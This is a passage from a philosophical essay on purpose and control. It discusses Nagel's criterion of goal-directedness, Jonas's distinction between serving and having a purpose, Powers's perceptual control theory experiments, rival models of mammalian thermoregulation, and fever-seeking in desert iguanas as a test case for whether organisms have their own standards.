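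On Nagel's account, one first specifies a state, G. A system is goal-directed with respect to G if, over some range of changes in one variable that would otherwise take the system out of G, other variables change to keep it there. He adds that the variables must be independent, meaning that at the outset any value of the disturbing variable can occur with any value of the correcting one. Their values then become correlated only through the system's operation.

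G is the state in which the noise is straight ahead. When the ship turns and the noise moves 10° to the left, the rudder may be in any position at first, and it takes a moment to swing over. If it jams, the torpedo stays 10° off course. When a small marble is 2 cm to one side of the bottom of a round bowl with a radius of 10 cm, gravity pulls it back along the slope with a fifth of its weight. The marble can't be off center without being pulled back, because its displacement fixes the restoring force at that instant. The displacement and the force therefore aren't independent, and the marble fails the test.

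The result depends on which variables one compares. Suppose a draught pushes the marble sideways. At first, a draught of any strength can occur with the marble in any position, and therefore with any restoring force. The marble then climbs the slope until the restoring force balances the draught. If the draught is the disturbance and gravity's pull is the correction, the two are independent, and the marble passes the test.

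Ktesibios's float valve behaves in the same way. Its cone sits on the float, so the height of the float fixes the opening of the valve, just as the marble's displacement fixes the force on it. The supply pressure, however, can have any value at any opening. Whichever comparison one chooses, it puts the float valve and the marble in the same class, although only the valve is a standard example of control.

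A defender of Nagel might say that a controller, unlike the marble's slope, takes time to respond. When the wiring is intact, a rudder can be in the wrong position for the noise mainly because of this delay. But it is hard to believe that a torpedo needs the delay to have a goal. If it did, a better torpedo with a faster rudder would come closer to failing the test, and one that responded instantly would not be goal-directed.

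The condition may also admit too much. Adding 0.01 mole of strong acid to a litre of pure water lowers its pH from 7 to 2. In a litre of buffer containing 0.1 mole each of acetic acid and sodium acetate, the same addition lowers the pH only from about 4.76 to 4.67, because the acetate takes up most of the acid. The amount of added acid and the amount of acetate already present can vary independently, and the reaction then compensates. By Nagel's test, the buffer seems to be directed towards a pH of 4.76.

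The control theory textbook's test, whether one could freeze half of the loop and watch the other half, handles the marble better. If someone holds the float still, the water level rises and falls with the supply pressure and the valve doesn't respond. The marble, like the pendulum, has no second system to freeze. The buffer is harder to classify because its acetate does change as the acid arrives, but a single reaction both registers the acid and corrects for it. Even if the test shows that something is a controller, it doesn't settle whether that controller has a purpose.

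### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking ships but, in his view, has no purpose of its own. The distinction resembles Pask's between a purpose for a system and a purpose of it, but Jonas used it to deny that such a machine has the second kind. William James had come close to this point earlier. Nahas quotes him as saying that the mind not only serves a final purpose but brings one, and notes that Perry agreed.

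If having a purpose is defined as not having got it from someone else, Jonas's argument begs the question. That definition would also wrongly exclude some human purposes. If an admiral orders a sailor to sink a ship and the sailor becomes determined to do it, he serves the admiral's purpose and has that purpose too. So the fact that the torpedo serves the navy doesn't show that it has no purpose. Jonas needs some further difference between the torpedo and the sailor.

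In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas argues that metabolism sets organisms apart from machines, because a machine exists whether it is running or at rest, whereas an organism has to keep going in order to exist. A torpedo can be stored for a year and still be the same torpedo, but a sailor who stops breathing for ten minutes will probably be dead. Because the sailor's existence depends on what he does, things can go well or badly for him, and Jonas thinks that only a being with such needs has purposes.

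This version doesn't beg the question in the same way, since one can examine a torpedo and a sailor and confirm the difference. It also doesn't exclude every possible machine. If someone built a device whose parts decayed unless it kept collecting material to replace them, Jonas's reason for excluding the torpedo would not apply to it.

The argument does assume the step from need to purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues would reject that step, because they found no qualitative difference between machines and organisms that required separate methods of study. It isn't obvious from ordinary cases either. The sailor may spend an evening trying to finish a crossword that has no bearing on his survival, and a honeybee usually dies from stinging a mammal. Jonas could reply that the crossword and the sting belong to lives that, as a whole, depend on activity. But then need would determine who can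 have purposes, and we would still have to find out some other way which purpose a particular act has.

Perry looked for the difference in learning instead. On his view, as Nahas describes it, one tendency in the animal drives repeated attempts and determines what counts as success, while the animal tries out other tendencies as means. We can properly say that the animal does one thing for the sake of another only when this happens. The simple torpedo doesn't meet this condition, because a miss would not change how it steers next time. A machine could meet the condition without a metabolism, though its makers might have built in the measure of success.

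Nahas sides with Jonas's tradition. He argues that there can be no goal without an agent to ascribe it to, and that the functions of artefacts depend on the goals of agents, so one can't explain agency by comparing organisms with machines. This argument is persuasive about what a torpedo is for, but less so about the bearing that its steering gear holds. A salvage crew could put a torpedo of unknown origin in a test tank, move a loudspeaker around it, and measure that bearing to within a degree without knowing whose ships it was built to sink.

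## Finding a reference value from outside by disturbing the system

The salvage crew would find the torpedo's bearing by moving the noise and watching the steering respond. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers from 1960 to 1988, William Powers recommends much the same procedure for animals and people. His perceptual control theory holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values. Nobody can see those values directly, but Powers argued that an outsider can discover them by experiment.

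### A knot over a mark

One of his demonstrations, described by Runkel (2003) in *Do it yourself*, uses two identical rubber bands knotted together. Two people sit at a table, and each hooks a finger through one end so that the knot is above a mark. One person, the controller, tries to keep the knot over the mark while the other, the experimenter, slowly moves the far end around. When the experimenter pulls away from the mark, the controller has to pull equally far the other way. An onlooker is likely to think the controller is reacting to the experimenter's hand, and may not notice that the knot stays in place. In Forssell's game version, in *A Do-It-Yourself Demonstration of the Phenomenon of Control*, the person who pulls isn't told about the mark and has to explain the other player's movements.

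Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a 32-second video of the demonstration. The two people in it held pens in the loops of the band, so their movements left lines on a whiteboard. Viewers had to guess what instruction the person on the left was following. None of about 100 visitors to university open days guessed correctly, and only 26 of 203 online viewers new to the demonstration did. Some thought the person was drawing something, such as a kangaroo boxing another kangaroo. In a third study, Willett and colleagues asked 40 viewers to watch the knot closely, and only five guessed correctly.

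These viewers' mistake was understandable, since people holding pens at a whiteboard look as if they are drawing, and the viewers couldn't pull on the rubber band in the video. But their answers were still wrong, because the person on the left had been instructed to do something other than draw a kangaroo. Watching seems a poor way to find a reference value, and Powers's test requires the observer to interfere.

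### Guess, disturb and compare

The observer first guesses which quantity the system controls, such as the position of the knot, then works out how far a disturbance would move that quantity if nothing opposed it. Runkel suggests hooking the controller's end of the bands over a fixed peg. If the experimenter then pulls six inches, the knot moves three. The experimenter repeats the pull with the controller's finger back in the loop. If the knot now moves only a tenth of an inch, something is cancelling nearly all of the disturbance.

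Powers gives the example of a soldier standing at attention with his arm straight down. A sideways force of 1 kilogram would swing a limp arm out by about 30 degrees, but the soldier's arm moves only 1 degree.

A small movement doesn't prove that anyone is controlling the knot, because a knot nailed to the table would also stay put. Likewise, a small change in pH doesn't prove that a chemical solution is a controller. Adding acid to the acetic acid buffer lowered its pH from 4.76 by about 0.09. The same amount of acid would have lowered the pH of an unbuffered solution from 4.76 to about 2, a change roughly thirty times as large. By this measure, the buffer resists disturbance as well as the soldier's arm does.

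So the observer must also check that the system senses the quantity. Covering the knot and the mark with a piece of cardboard ruins the control, but covering the experimenter's hand makes no difference. The controller is therefore not copying the hand. Neither the buffer nor the nail has a sensor to cover.

If the knot moves the full three inches, this counts against control only if the disturbance was slow and weak enough to oppose. Runkel warns the experimenter to move slowly, because nobody can counter a pull that is faster than their reaction time. A sudden jerk would move the knot three inches even with a skilled controller. Runkel's claim that the test is infallible when it rules out control is therefore slightly too strong.

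A reference value can also change during the test, as it does in a fever. Powers imagines the soldier pointing at a passing helicopter. If someone pushes the arm briefly, the soldier resists, but over several seconds the arm moves steadily with the helicopter. Powers explains this with two control systems. One keeps the arm pointed at the helicopter by changing the reference position of the other. While the helicopter hovers, pushing the arm reveals only the system that controls position. To find the one that controls pointing, the observer has to radio the pilot and ask him to move the helicopter.

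### The level at which effort stops

Even when the observer has found the right variable, its usual value is not exactly the reference value. Powers defines the reference level as the level at which the system produces no error-correcting output. When the soldier in Powers's example holds his arm out horizontally, his muscles have to support its weight, a force of 10 kilograms. An upward push of 10 kilograms would let the muscles relax, and the arm would then be at its reference position.

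For a simple system in a steady state, his equations amount to

p = (G r + d)/(1 + G),

where p is the sensed quantity, r is the reference value, G is the gain, and d is the value that p would have if the system did nothing. The formula follows from two assumptions: the system's output is G(r − p), and this output adds to d to give p.

Suppose a house has a heater whose output varies smoothly, and r is 20 °C. Then d is the temperature the house would have without heating, and the output below is how many degrees the heater adds.

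| Temperature without heating, d (°C) | House, G = 100 (°C) | Output, G = 100 | House, G = 1 (°C) | Output, G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.85 | 14.85 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 19.90 | 9.90 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

When d rises from 5 to 10, an unheated house warms by 5 degrees. With a gain of 100 the house warms by 0.05 degrees, and with a gain of 1 it warms by 2.5. In general, a gain of G reduces the change to 1/(1 + G) of what it would be without control. The soldier's arm moved a thirtieth as far as a limp one, so its gain is 29.

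An observer can find the reference value by waiting for weather in which the heater's output just falls to zero. This gives 20 °C with either gain. The usual temperature of the house would give 12.5 °C in one month and 15 °C in another, because the weak heater never brings the house near 20 °C in cold weather. Powers suggests a similar measurement for a rat that presses a lever for food. The experimenter adds free pellets at an increasing rate until the rat just stops pressing, and that rate is the reference value.

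In his later tracking experiments, Powers defined the reference value differently, as the value of the input when no net disturbance is acting. Setting d to zero in the formula gives 19.8 °C for the strong heater but only 10 °C for the weak one. The result also depends on the temperature scale, because 0 °F is colder than 0 °C. This hardly matters when the gain is high or the experimenter can switch the disturbance off, but the definition by effort avoids the problem.

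Defining the reference value as the value at which the system makes no effort requires deciding what output counts as no effort. If it means a closed throttle, the adjusted cruise control's reference value is 65.65 mph, a speed the car would reach on a downhill grade of about 13%. If it means the standing 6.5 degrees of throttle, so that only departures from that angle count as correcting error, the reference value is 65 mph again. A relaxed muscle or an unlit furnace is a more natural zero, so in those cases the observer has little to choose.

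Watt's governor has no such natural zero. If we count the closing of the valve as its output, the output falls to zero at 54.6 rpm, where the arms hang straight down, but if we count the steam it lets through, the output doesn't reach zero at any finite speed in Pontryagin's model. Powers's definition therefore doesn't supply the fixed setpoint that the governor seemed to lack.

The definition needs a small adjustment for the miscalibrated room thermostat, because the furnace is off at every temperature above 22.5 °C. The observer has to look for the two temperatures at which the furnace starts and stops. The observer would learn nothing from this about the number on the dial or the temperature the occupant wants.

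### One handle and four cursors

*Quantitative analysis of purposive systems* (Powers, 1978) reports six experiments on people. In the simplest, a practised subject used a handle to keep a bar of light, the cursor, level with the middle of a screen. A computer set the cursor's position by adding a slowly varying random number, the disturbance, to the handle's position. In a typical 60-second run, the cursor's departures from its reference position averaged about 2% of the full scale, and the handle's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

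The correlation between the disturbance and the handle was normally above 0.99, although the subject could detect the disturbance only through the cursor. The correlation between the cursor and the handle was normally below 0.1. A psychologist who used correlations to find the cause of the hand's movements would rule out the cursor, which was the only thing the subject was responding to. Powers then asked subjects to hold the cursor at another height of their choice, and they did it equally well. The apparatus was the same, so it could not have determined the reference value.

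A later experiment put four cursors side by side, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved the first and third cursors one way and the second and fourth the other way. The subject picked one cursor and held it steady, and the experimenter had to identify it from the data. For each cursor, Powers calculated a stability factor,

S = 1 − √(V_exp/V_obs).

V_obs is the cursor's observed variance, and V_exp is the variance expected if the handle and the disturbance had varied independently. For the chosen cursor, S was typically between −4 and −9, so the cursor varied between a fifth and a tenth as much as it would have by chance. For the other three, S ranged from −1 to 1 in short runs and came close to zero in runs of ten minutes. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard destroyed control, but covering the others had no effect.

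The subject could also use the handle to keep two cursors level with each other, three in a straight line, or three at a fixed angle. Powers counts at least 16 such possibilities, but a subject can control only one at a time because the handle moves in only one dimension. The handle affects all of them at every moment, so neither the handle nor the screen determines which one stays constant. Powers concludes that the person does. He gives typical results rather than figures for each subject, but the stability factors are far enough from zero to leave little doubt about which cursor the subject was controlling.

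### Four blunders

In the same paper, Powers blames four blunders for the failure of control theory to change psychology. One was to dismiss the theory as a mere analogy between people and machines. Powers replies that the analogy ran the other way, because the control engineers of the 1930s had to study how people did certain jobs before they could build machines to do them. Another was to describe control from an onlooker's point of view. Onlookers notice an action's effects on the world, but a control system can work only with the effects it senses.

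In the other two blunders, psychologists misplaced the reference value. A diagram that Norbert Wiener published in 1948 has an arrow marked "input" entering the comparator. The arrow stands for the reference value, but psychologists took it for a sensory stimulus. Finally, psychologists who studied people operating machines treated the experimenter's target as the subject's.

In a standard diagram of a tracking experiment, the subject receives an "error", the distance between the cursor and a target mark. Powers objects that this distance is only something the subject sees. A helmsman may hold the compass several degrees off the intended course to allow for the difference between magnetic and true north. Likewise, a subject could choose to hold the cursor a centimetre above the mark. The experimenter would see a constant error of a centimetre, and could remove it only by stopping the experiment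 and persuading the subject to aim at the mark. Once the subject agrees, the experimenter assumes in the analysis that the intended distance is zero, and the results no longer show that the subject could choose another.

This criticism is sound. As with the miscalibrated thermostat, a fault by someone else's standard is not the same as the difference that drives the correction. For this subject, that difference may be close to zero.

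### Does the place of the knob matter?

Engineers draw the reference value as an input because a user sets it from outside. Powers (1993) says in *The Dispute Over Control Theory* that in an organism, the "user" is a higher system inside the same body. His example is a boiler attendant whose supervisor tells him to hold the steam at 300 pounds per square inch. The gauge shows the actual pressure, but once the supervisor leaves, nothing in front of the attendant shows the target of 300, so he must carry that reference value in his head.

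But the 300 came from the supervisor, who could later change it to 320. So when Powers says that reference signals in living things are not accessible from outside, he can only mean that they are not directly accessible. The supervisor needs the attendant's agreement to change the value, whereas anyone can change a machine's setpoint by turning a dial.

The knob can also be inside or outside a device without affecting the rest of the loop. Powers mentions a home thermostat with a small computer that lowers the reference value from 68 °F by day to 62 °F at night. The "user" is inside the thermostat if the computer is in its case, and outside if the computer is in a separate box connected by a wire. The house temperatures are the same either way, and someone who disturbs them by opening windows will find a reference value of 68 °F by day and 62 °F at night.

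The origin of a reference value also makes little difference to its effects. Runkel describes a version of the rubber-band game in which both players are controllers, with marks a quarter of an inch apart. If both insist, they pull harder and harder until a band breaks. The broken band, like the load that drifted between the two generators, results from two reference values that differ slightly. It would break whether the players had chosen their marks or accepted them from somebody else.

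An inaccessible knob is not enough to make a goal the system's own. If a landlord glues a thermostat's dial at 20, nobody can set it from outside any more, but this hardly gives the thermostat a purpose. The knob's location still matters to anyone who wants to change the value, and an experimenter who can't reach the knob has more reason to measure the value instead of assuming it.

### Variables that change together

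Powers's test can reject a guess about which variable a system controls, but an observer has to supply the guess, and several guesses may pass. If an observer opens the windows of a house, the air in the room and the metal strip in the thermostat will both return to about 22 °C. The two temperatures rise and fall together, much as arm angle and engine speed do in Watt's governor, so the observer can't tell from this disturbance which one the thermostat controls.

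A different disturbance can show which temperature the thermostat controls. Suppose the observer uses a small lamp to keep the strip 3 degrees warmer than the room. The strip will stay near 22 °C and the room will fall to about 19. So the thermostat controls the strip's temperature, and the room's temperature only follows. If the observer also pressed lightly on the strip, the contacts would open and close at the same positions as before but at different temperatures. This makes the position of the strip's free end a better candidate for the controlled variable than the strip's temperature.

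The rubber bands allow similar refinements. If the experimenter moves the paper with the mark on it, the controller moves the knot too, so the controlled variable is the distance between the knot and the mark, not the knot's position on the table. The experimenter could also switch to a band twice as stiff, to test again whether the controller is copying the experimenter's hand. To keep the knot in place, the controller would then have to stretch the weaker band twice as far as the experimenter stretches the stiffer one. Someone who mirrored the experimenter's movements would let the knot drift off the mark.

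This process is not guaranteed to end, because two variables that have changed together under every disturbance so far may change separately under the next. In practice, the observer stops when the remaining candidates differ only in circumstances that don't matter for the observer's purpose. A householder can say that the thermostat controls the room's temperature, provided nobody hangs a lamp beside it. The householder chooses to stop there, but a lamp would warm the thermostat's sensor regardless of that choice.

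Runkel describes a game for practising this. One player lays out four coins in a pattern and writes down its definition. The other player, the guesser, moves a coin, and the first player either corrects the move or says "no error". Suppose the coins lie in a straight line. Pushing the last one sideways tests whether the pattern includes all four coins or only three, and sliding it along the line tests whether the spacing matters. The guesser continues until sure they can make three moves that will bring a correction and three that won't.

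Even then, the two players' definitions may differ. One of Runkel's suggested patterns is that the line joining coins A and C must cross the line joining coins B and D. A guesser might instead write that A, B, C and D must be the corners, in that order, of a four-sided figure with no dent in it. These two rules allow exactly the same arrangements, so moving the coins can't show which one the first player had in mind. But the guesser has correctly identified every arrangement that the first player will leave alone.

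## Body temperature: a regulated value that no one set

Human body temperature stays near 37 °C in summer and winter. No engineer chose that value, and the body has no dial setting that its temperature could fail to match. If a setpoint has to come from a designer or a user, the body doesn't have one.

A mammal can change its temperature by moving somewhere else, widening or narrowing the blood vessels in its skin, sweating, panting, shivering, or producing heat in brown fat. Physiologists call these responses effectors and disagree about how the effectors come to work together. On one view, the brain compares a sensed temperature with a setpoint. On the other, each effector has its own threshold, and nothing in the body represents the temperature that results.

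### A setpoint in the brain

In the 1960s the physiologist H. T. Hammel proposed that the brain contains a physical setpoint. He placed it in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, where many neurons respond to warmth. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, give his equation as

R − R₀ = α(T_h − T_set).

R₀ is the animal's basal metabolic level, R is the level during the response, T_h is the temperature of the hypothalamus, and α is the gain. For heat production α must be negative, so that a cold hypothalamus raises R.

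Hammel suggested that warm-sensitive neurons sense T_h, temperature-insensitive neurons specify T_set, and two further groups of neurons drive heat loss and heat production. In his model, the body therefore has the parts that Ktesibios's float valve lacked. Experiments supported the proposal by showing that warming or cooling the preoptic area alone can make an animal pant or shiver.

Hammel soon had to let the setpoint vary. In his experiments on dogs, T_set was 38.8 °C in a room at 23 °C and 41 °C in a room at 13.3 °C. He explained that cold skin raises the setpoint, so a hypothalamus whose temperature hasn't changed is now below it, and the dog produces more heat. This explains the extra heat well, but it means that T_set is not simply the temperature the dog stays near. It resembles the steady arm angle in the predictive description of Watt's governor, which changed whenever the load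 did.

### Several thresholds and a balance point

Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, argues that each effector belongs to its own loop rather than to a single controller. Each loop runs from temperature sensors through a chain of neurons to the response, and activates at a particular combination of skin and deep-body temperatures. No neurons compute an average body temperature or compare it with a reference. The loops affect one another mainly because they all act on the same body. Shivering, for example, warms the body and so brings it closer to the threshold for sweating. Romanovsky calls the resulting regulated temperature the balance point.

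As a simple model, suppose a resting body produces 80 watts of heat and loses 8 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air. Shivering adds 200 watts for every degree the body is below 36.8 °C, and sweating removes 200 watts for every degree it is above 37.2 °C. Without shivering or sweating, the body would settle at 27 °C in 17 °C air and at 47 °C in 37 °C air.

| Air (°C) | Body, usual thresholds (°C) | Body, both thresholds 2° lower (°C) | Body, only shivering threshold 2° lower (°C) |
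|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 36.4 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| 27 | 37.0 | 35.3 | 37.0 |
| 37 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 37.6 |

The body stays close to 37 °C, although neither threshold is 37. A controller that stored 37.0 and ignored differences smaller than 0.2 would produce the same temperatures, and lowering its stored number to 35.0 would produce those in the third column. These temperatures alone therefore don't favour Romanovsky's description. The last column does favour it, because a single stored number can't fall by two degrees for shivering and stay where it is for sweating.

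Romanovsky cites a case much like the one in the last column. In endotoxin shock, a severe reaction to a bacterial toxin, the hypothalamic temperature at which an animal starts producing extra heat falls by about 2 °C. The temperature at which its tail blood vessels widen to release heat falls by at most a few tenths of a degree.

Defenders of a unified system reply that another system may be controlling the blood vessels. An animal in shock needs to keep them narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so they are not available for cooling. Romanovsky accepts that something like this may explain the response, but says the question is whether thresholds can move independently, and they can. His opponents could still keep one setpoint and add a separate correction for each effector. As with the cruise control's adjustable reference, the equations would still give the right results. But if each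 correction can change on its own, the common setpoint no longer predicts when any effector will start.

Brain damage also separates the loops. Rats with a damaged preoptic area lose their automatic responses to heat and cold, but they still seek warm or cold places. Anatomists have traced partly different pathways from the brain to brown fat, the blood vessels of the tail and the muscles that shiver. They have not found the network that was thought to coordinate them.

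This evidence counts heavily against one central setpoint, including the kind of internal reference signal that Powers described, at least for body temperature as a whole. The body could still have reference values in the form of thresholds. A threshold is a definite temperature at which something starts, like the temperature at which the thermostat's contacts close, and neither the neuron nor the metal strip needs to store a number. *Revisiting Concepts of Thermal Physiology* (Mitchell, Maloney and colleagues, 2025) uses "set point" to mean the threshold of a single effector.

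They find no evidence that any animal uses integral control for its temperature. On their account, a hot animal's temperature therefore settles above the threshold and stays there while the heat load lasts, much as a governed engine settles at a different speed under a different load. If a panting animal cooled to the temperature at which panting starts, it would stop panting while still in the heat.

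### Which temperature does the body regulate?

Kanosue, Crawshaw and colleagues (2010), in *Concepts to utilize in describing thermoregulation and neurophysiological evidence*, hold that the thermoregulatory system's main job is to defend the body's core temperature. According to Bechtel and Bich, Kanosue and colleagues accept that several fairly independent mechanisms do this, but object to the term "balance point". Any temperature at which a body stabilises would count as a balance point, even if nothing were regulating it, as when a corpse settles at a steady temperature.

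The objection fits the wording better than it fits Romanovsky's usage, since he uses the term only for the regulated level. Disturbing the body shows the difference. If the air warms by 20 degrees, a corpse eventually warms by 20 degrees, while the body in the model warms by about 1.2. Kanosue and colleagues' own term, "regulated T_core", doesn't require any part of the body to represent that temperature either, so the two sides could agree on every prediction in the table.

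They disagree more substantially about which temperature is regulated. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it is an integrated temperature, which combines temperatures from many parts of the body, including the skin. This fits an old observation that armadillos exposed to cold became warmer in the core. If only core temperature were regulated, this warming would be an error, but in an integrated temperature a slightly warm core may offset cold skin. Romanovsky denies that the nervous system computes any such average. In rams, heating the scrotum can lower core temperature by several degrees, whereas heating an equal area of skin on the trunk doesn't. This suggests that an average, if there is one, gives some parts of the body extra weight.

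*The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) presents the federation of independent loops as a consensus, but that seems premature. A textbook extract, Human Kinetics' *Thermoregulatory control remains controversial*, lists three rival models, in one of which the body regulates its heat content rather than its temperature. These are disagreements about physiology, and better experiments could settle them. In all of the models, when a rat starts to shiver does not depend on an observer.

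### Lizards that choose a fever

A person with a temperature of 39 °C may have a fever or may have just run a race. The runner sweats because their muscles are producing heat faster than usual, while someone whose fever is rising shivers and reaches for another blanket. If both cooled to 38 °C, the runner would sweat less and the feverish person would shiver harder. The runner's temperature has therefore risen despite the responses to it, while the feverish person's has risen because of them.

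The contrast is easier to see in lizards, which regulate their temperature largely by moving. Vaughn, Bernheim and Kluger (1974), in *Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis*, asked whether such an animal could have a fever. They studied the desert iguana, which keeps its body near 38.5 °C when it can choose among places of different temperatures. They describe a chamber with one end at room temperature and the other heated to about 50 °C, which would kill the lizard. The lizard has to move back and forth, so one can determine a high and a low setpoint, the body temperatures at which it leaves the hot side and the cool side.

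*Fever and antipyresis in the lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis* reports an experiment in which researchers injected nine of these lizards with four billion dead *Aeromonas hydrophila* bacteria. The lizards lived in an artificial desert where daytime temperatures ranged from 30 to 55 °C depending on the spot. Their body temperature rose by 2.7 °C on the day of the injection and averaged 41.6 °C the next day, 4.2 °C above its level on the control day.

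These lizards had not lost control of their temperature. They had cooler places to go, and they were well enough to leave the hottest spots, since staying there at 55 °C would have killed them. Vaughn and colleagues mention that control does fail after damage to the posterior hypothalamus, when neither lizards nor mammals can maintain a high body temperature.

Not every lizard does this. In *Pyrogens fail to produce fever in a cordylid lizard*, the same number of dead bacteria of the same species did not change the temperatures selected by another lizard, *Cordylus cataphractus*. Giacometti, Servino and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *When cold-bloods heat up* that this kind of fever varies widely across reptile and amphibian species.

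Fever helps the desert iguana survive. In *Fever and survival* (1975), experimenters infected lizards with live bacteria and kept them at 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C. Higher temperatures significantly increased survival. Since the experimenters assigned the temperatures, the difference can't be due to healthier lizards choosing warmer places. *Effects of fever on host defense mechanisms after infection in the lizard* (Bernheim, Bodel and colleagues, 1978) gives a likely reason. Within 6 to 12 hours of infection, lizards at 41 °C had a tenth to a hundredth as many bacteria in their tissues as lizards at 35 or 38 °C, and no bacteria grew from their blood.

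*Fever* (1976) reports another experiment, in which twelve infected lizards received sodium salicylate, a fever-reducing drug related to aspirin. Five still warmed by at least 0.6 °C, and all five survived the week. The other seven developed no fever and died within three days. If survival were unrelated to fever, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 800 times. But the sickest lizards may have been the least able to seek warmth, so this result is weaker evidence that fever improves survival than the experiment with assigned temperatures.

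The thermostat had two kinds of error, the difference that drives the furnace and the fault that the occupant complains about. In an infected lizard at 38 °C, the two usually occur together. The lizard is below the temperature at which it now stops seeking warmth, and it is also more likely to die. The experiments separated the two. Lizards injected with dead bacteria sought extra warmth although they had no growing infection to fight, while the seven drugged lizards had a growing infection and didn't seek it. Neither case required anyone to compare a thermometer with a dial, as a repairman would with a thermostat. If the seven lizards' temperature was at fault, the evidence was that they died.

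### How homeostasis became negative feedback

Calling this a fault assumes that survival is the right standard. Bechtel and Bich think physiologists began with a standard of this kind and then partly lost sight of it.

In 1878 the French physiologist Claude Bernard wrote that a constant internal environment, meaning the fluids that bathe the tissues, is the condition of free life. He added that the body maintains the conditions its parts need to live. Walter Cannon, who coined the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s, chose "homeo" because it means similar, not the same. He gave a normal daily range of 36.3 to 37.3 °C for human temperature and described defences that act in sequence. In the cold, blood vessels narrow, then adrenaline raises heat production, and shivering follows if that isn't enough.

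On Bechtel and Bich's account, the cyberneticians of the 1940s replaced this broad idea with one mechanism, negative feedback that returns a variable to a setpoint. Physiologists adopted the narrower idea, and by 1982 a widely used textbook described homeostasis as the maintenance of constant conditions and stated that essentially all the body's control mechanisms work by negative feedback.

Much of what animals do doesn't fit the model of correcting errors from a fixed setpoint well. A camel in the desert lets its temperature climb to nearly 41 °C by day and fall as low as 34.2 °C at night. It would be in error most of the time if its setpoint were fixed at 37 °C, but it saves water by warming up instead of sweating. Animals also act before any error exists. In one experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, people resting in a warm room began to sweat within 1.5 seconds of starting to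 exercise, before their temperature could have changed. A squirrel monkey whose lights came on eight hours late still warmed up at the usual time, reaching about 70% of its daytime temperature in the dark.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that anticipation is only an educated guess, which feedback has to correct. For example, an animal can't know in advance how much of its sweat will drip off without evaporating. Bechtel and Bich can accept this. They object to defining homeostasis as feedback to a setpoint, but they don't deny that the body uses feedback.

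They propose instead that homeostasis is the activity by which an organism maintains itself. An organism consists of mechanisms that do its basic work, such as digesting food and repairing tissue, and many others that control those mechanisms. No controller is in charge of the rest. Each responds to certain conditions and changes others, and together they usually keep the organism alive. A steady temperature may help keep the organism alive, or it may be a side effect of several controllers, and the organism may do better by letting its temperature change.

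For contrast, Bechtel and Bich describe Watt's governor as having a setpoint fixed by its design. The governor is a poor example because it stores no setpoint, and in that respect a body is more like a governor than a digital thermostat. Their better point is that the body makes and repairs its own controllers, whereas the governor doesn't make its own arms and hinges.

### Natural selection as a calibrator

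There are two main ways to argue that an organism's standards are its own, and one appeals to natural selection. The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others hold that a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that explains why it spread. If lizards that sought warmth when infected left more offspring, then fever has the function of fighting infection, and the seven drugged lizards failed to do something they were supposed to do. Bechtel's earlier analysis of the governor worked the same way, except that Watt did the selecting.

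Given that similarity, one could object that natural selection looks like one more outside calibrator. It happened before any living lizard hatched, just as Watt's design work happened outside the governor.

The comparison fails in one respect, because a repairman who calibrates a thermostat has a temperature in mind and selection doesn't. Lizards with different thresholds bred, and some left more descendants than others. Selection also doesn't need to be exact. Bechtel and Bich cite the physiologist Lloyd Partridge, who argued that evolved controllers only have to be good enough, and they add that a variant can persist merely because it does no serious harm. There may be no answer to whether selection favoured 38.5 °C over 38.4 °C.

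But the objection doesn't need a calibrator who has a target. Suppose a breeder infects lizards in every generation and breeds from the survivors until their descendants all seek warmth when they are ill. These lizards could have the same neurons and thresholds as wild ones. If the breeder's choices don't make fever the lizards' own standard, it is hard to see how unplanned deaths in the desert could. Selection explains why the thresholds are where they are, just as the sculptor's work explains the statue's weight, but not why missing them would be bad for the lizard.

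Selection can also favour what is bad for the animal. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upriver, spawn once and die. Such a salmon has done well by the standard of leaving descendants, but it has not kept itself alive. Conversely, the fever of the first lizard to seek warmth when infected had no history of selection, and therefore no function on this account, even if it saved the lizard's life.

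### Self-maintenance and the system that persists

The other argument avoids both problems because it is based on what the organism is doing now. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009) argue that a system has its own norms if it has to maintain certain conditions to continue existing. In a related account of function from the same year, Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno argue that a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, pumps blood to the tissues that keep it alive.

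This is close to Jonas's argument from metabolism, but it is more specific about which values matter. At around 45 °C proteins begin to lose their shape, and cells can no longer make new protein and DNA properly. A mammal that stays that hot dies, along with every mechanism that was regulating its temperature. The miscalibrated thermostat can keep a room two degrees too warm for fifty years without endangering its strip or its contacts. On this account, the lizard fails when it doesn't seek warmth, whether or not anyone wants it to live.

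To say that a system maintains itself, one has to say what would count as the same system continuing. Honeybees keep the part of the hive that holds their young near 35 °C, warming it with their flight muscles and cooling it by fanning. A worker that wears itself out doing this has failed to maintain the system if the system is the bee, but has succeeded if it is the colony. A lizard that sheds its tail to escape a hawk has either lost part of the system or saved the system, depending on whether the tail was essential. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about boundaries in their reply to Barandiaran and colleagues.

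Bechtel and Bich's description of organisms suggests a way to find where an organism ends. Its parts make and repair one another and supply one another with what they need, so one can trace these relations to its boundary. This test rules out many arbitrary choices. Drawing a line round a lizard and the rock beneath it doesn't make them a self-maintaining system, because the lizard doesn't repair the rock. But the test may pick out a cell, a bee and a colony all at once. Having to choose among them has little effect on the facts about temperature, because it can be true both that a particular bee will die at 45 °C and that its colony will survive.

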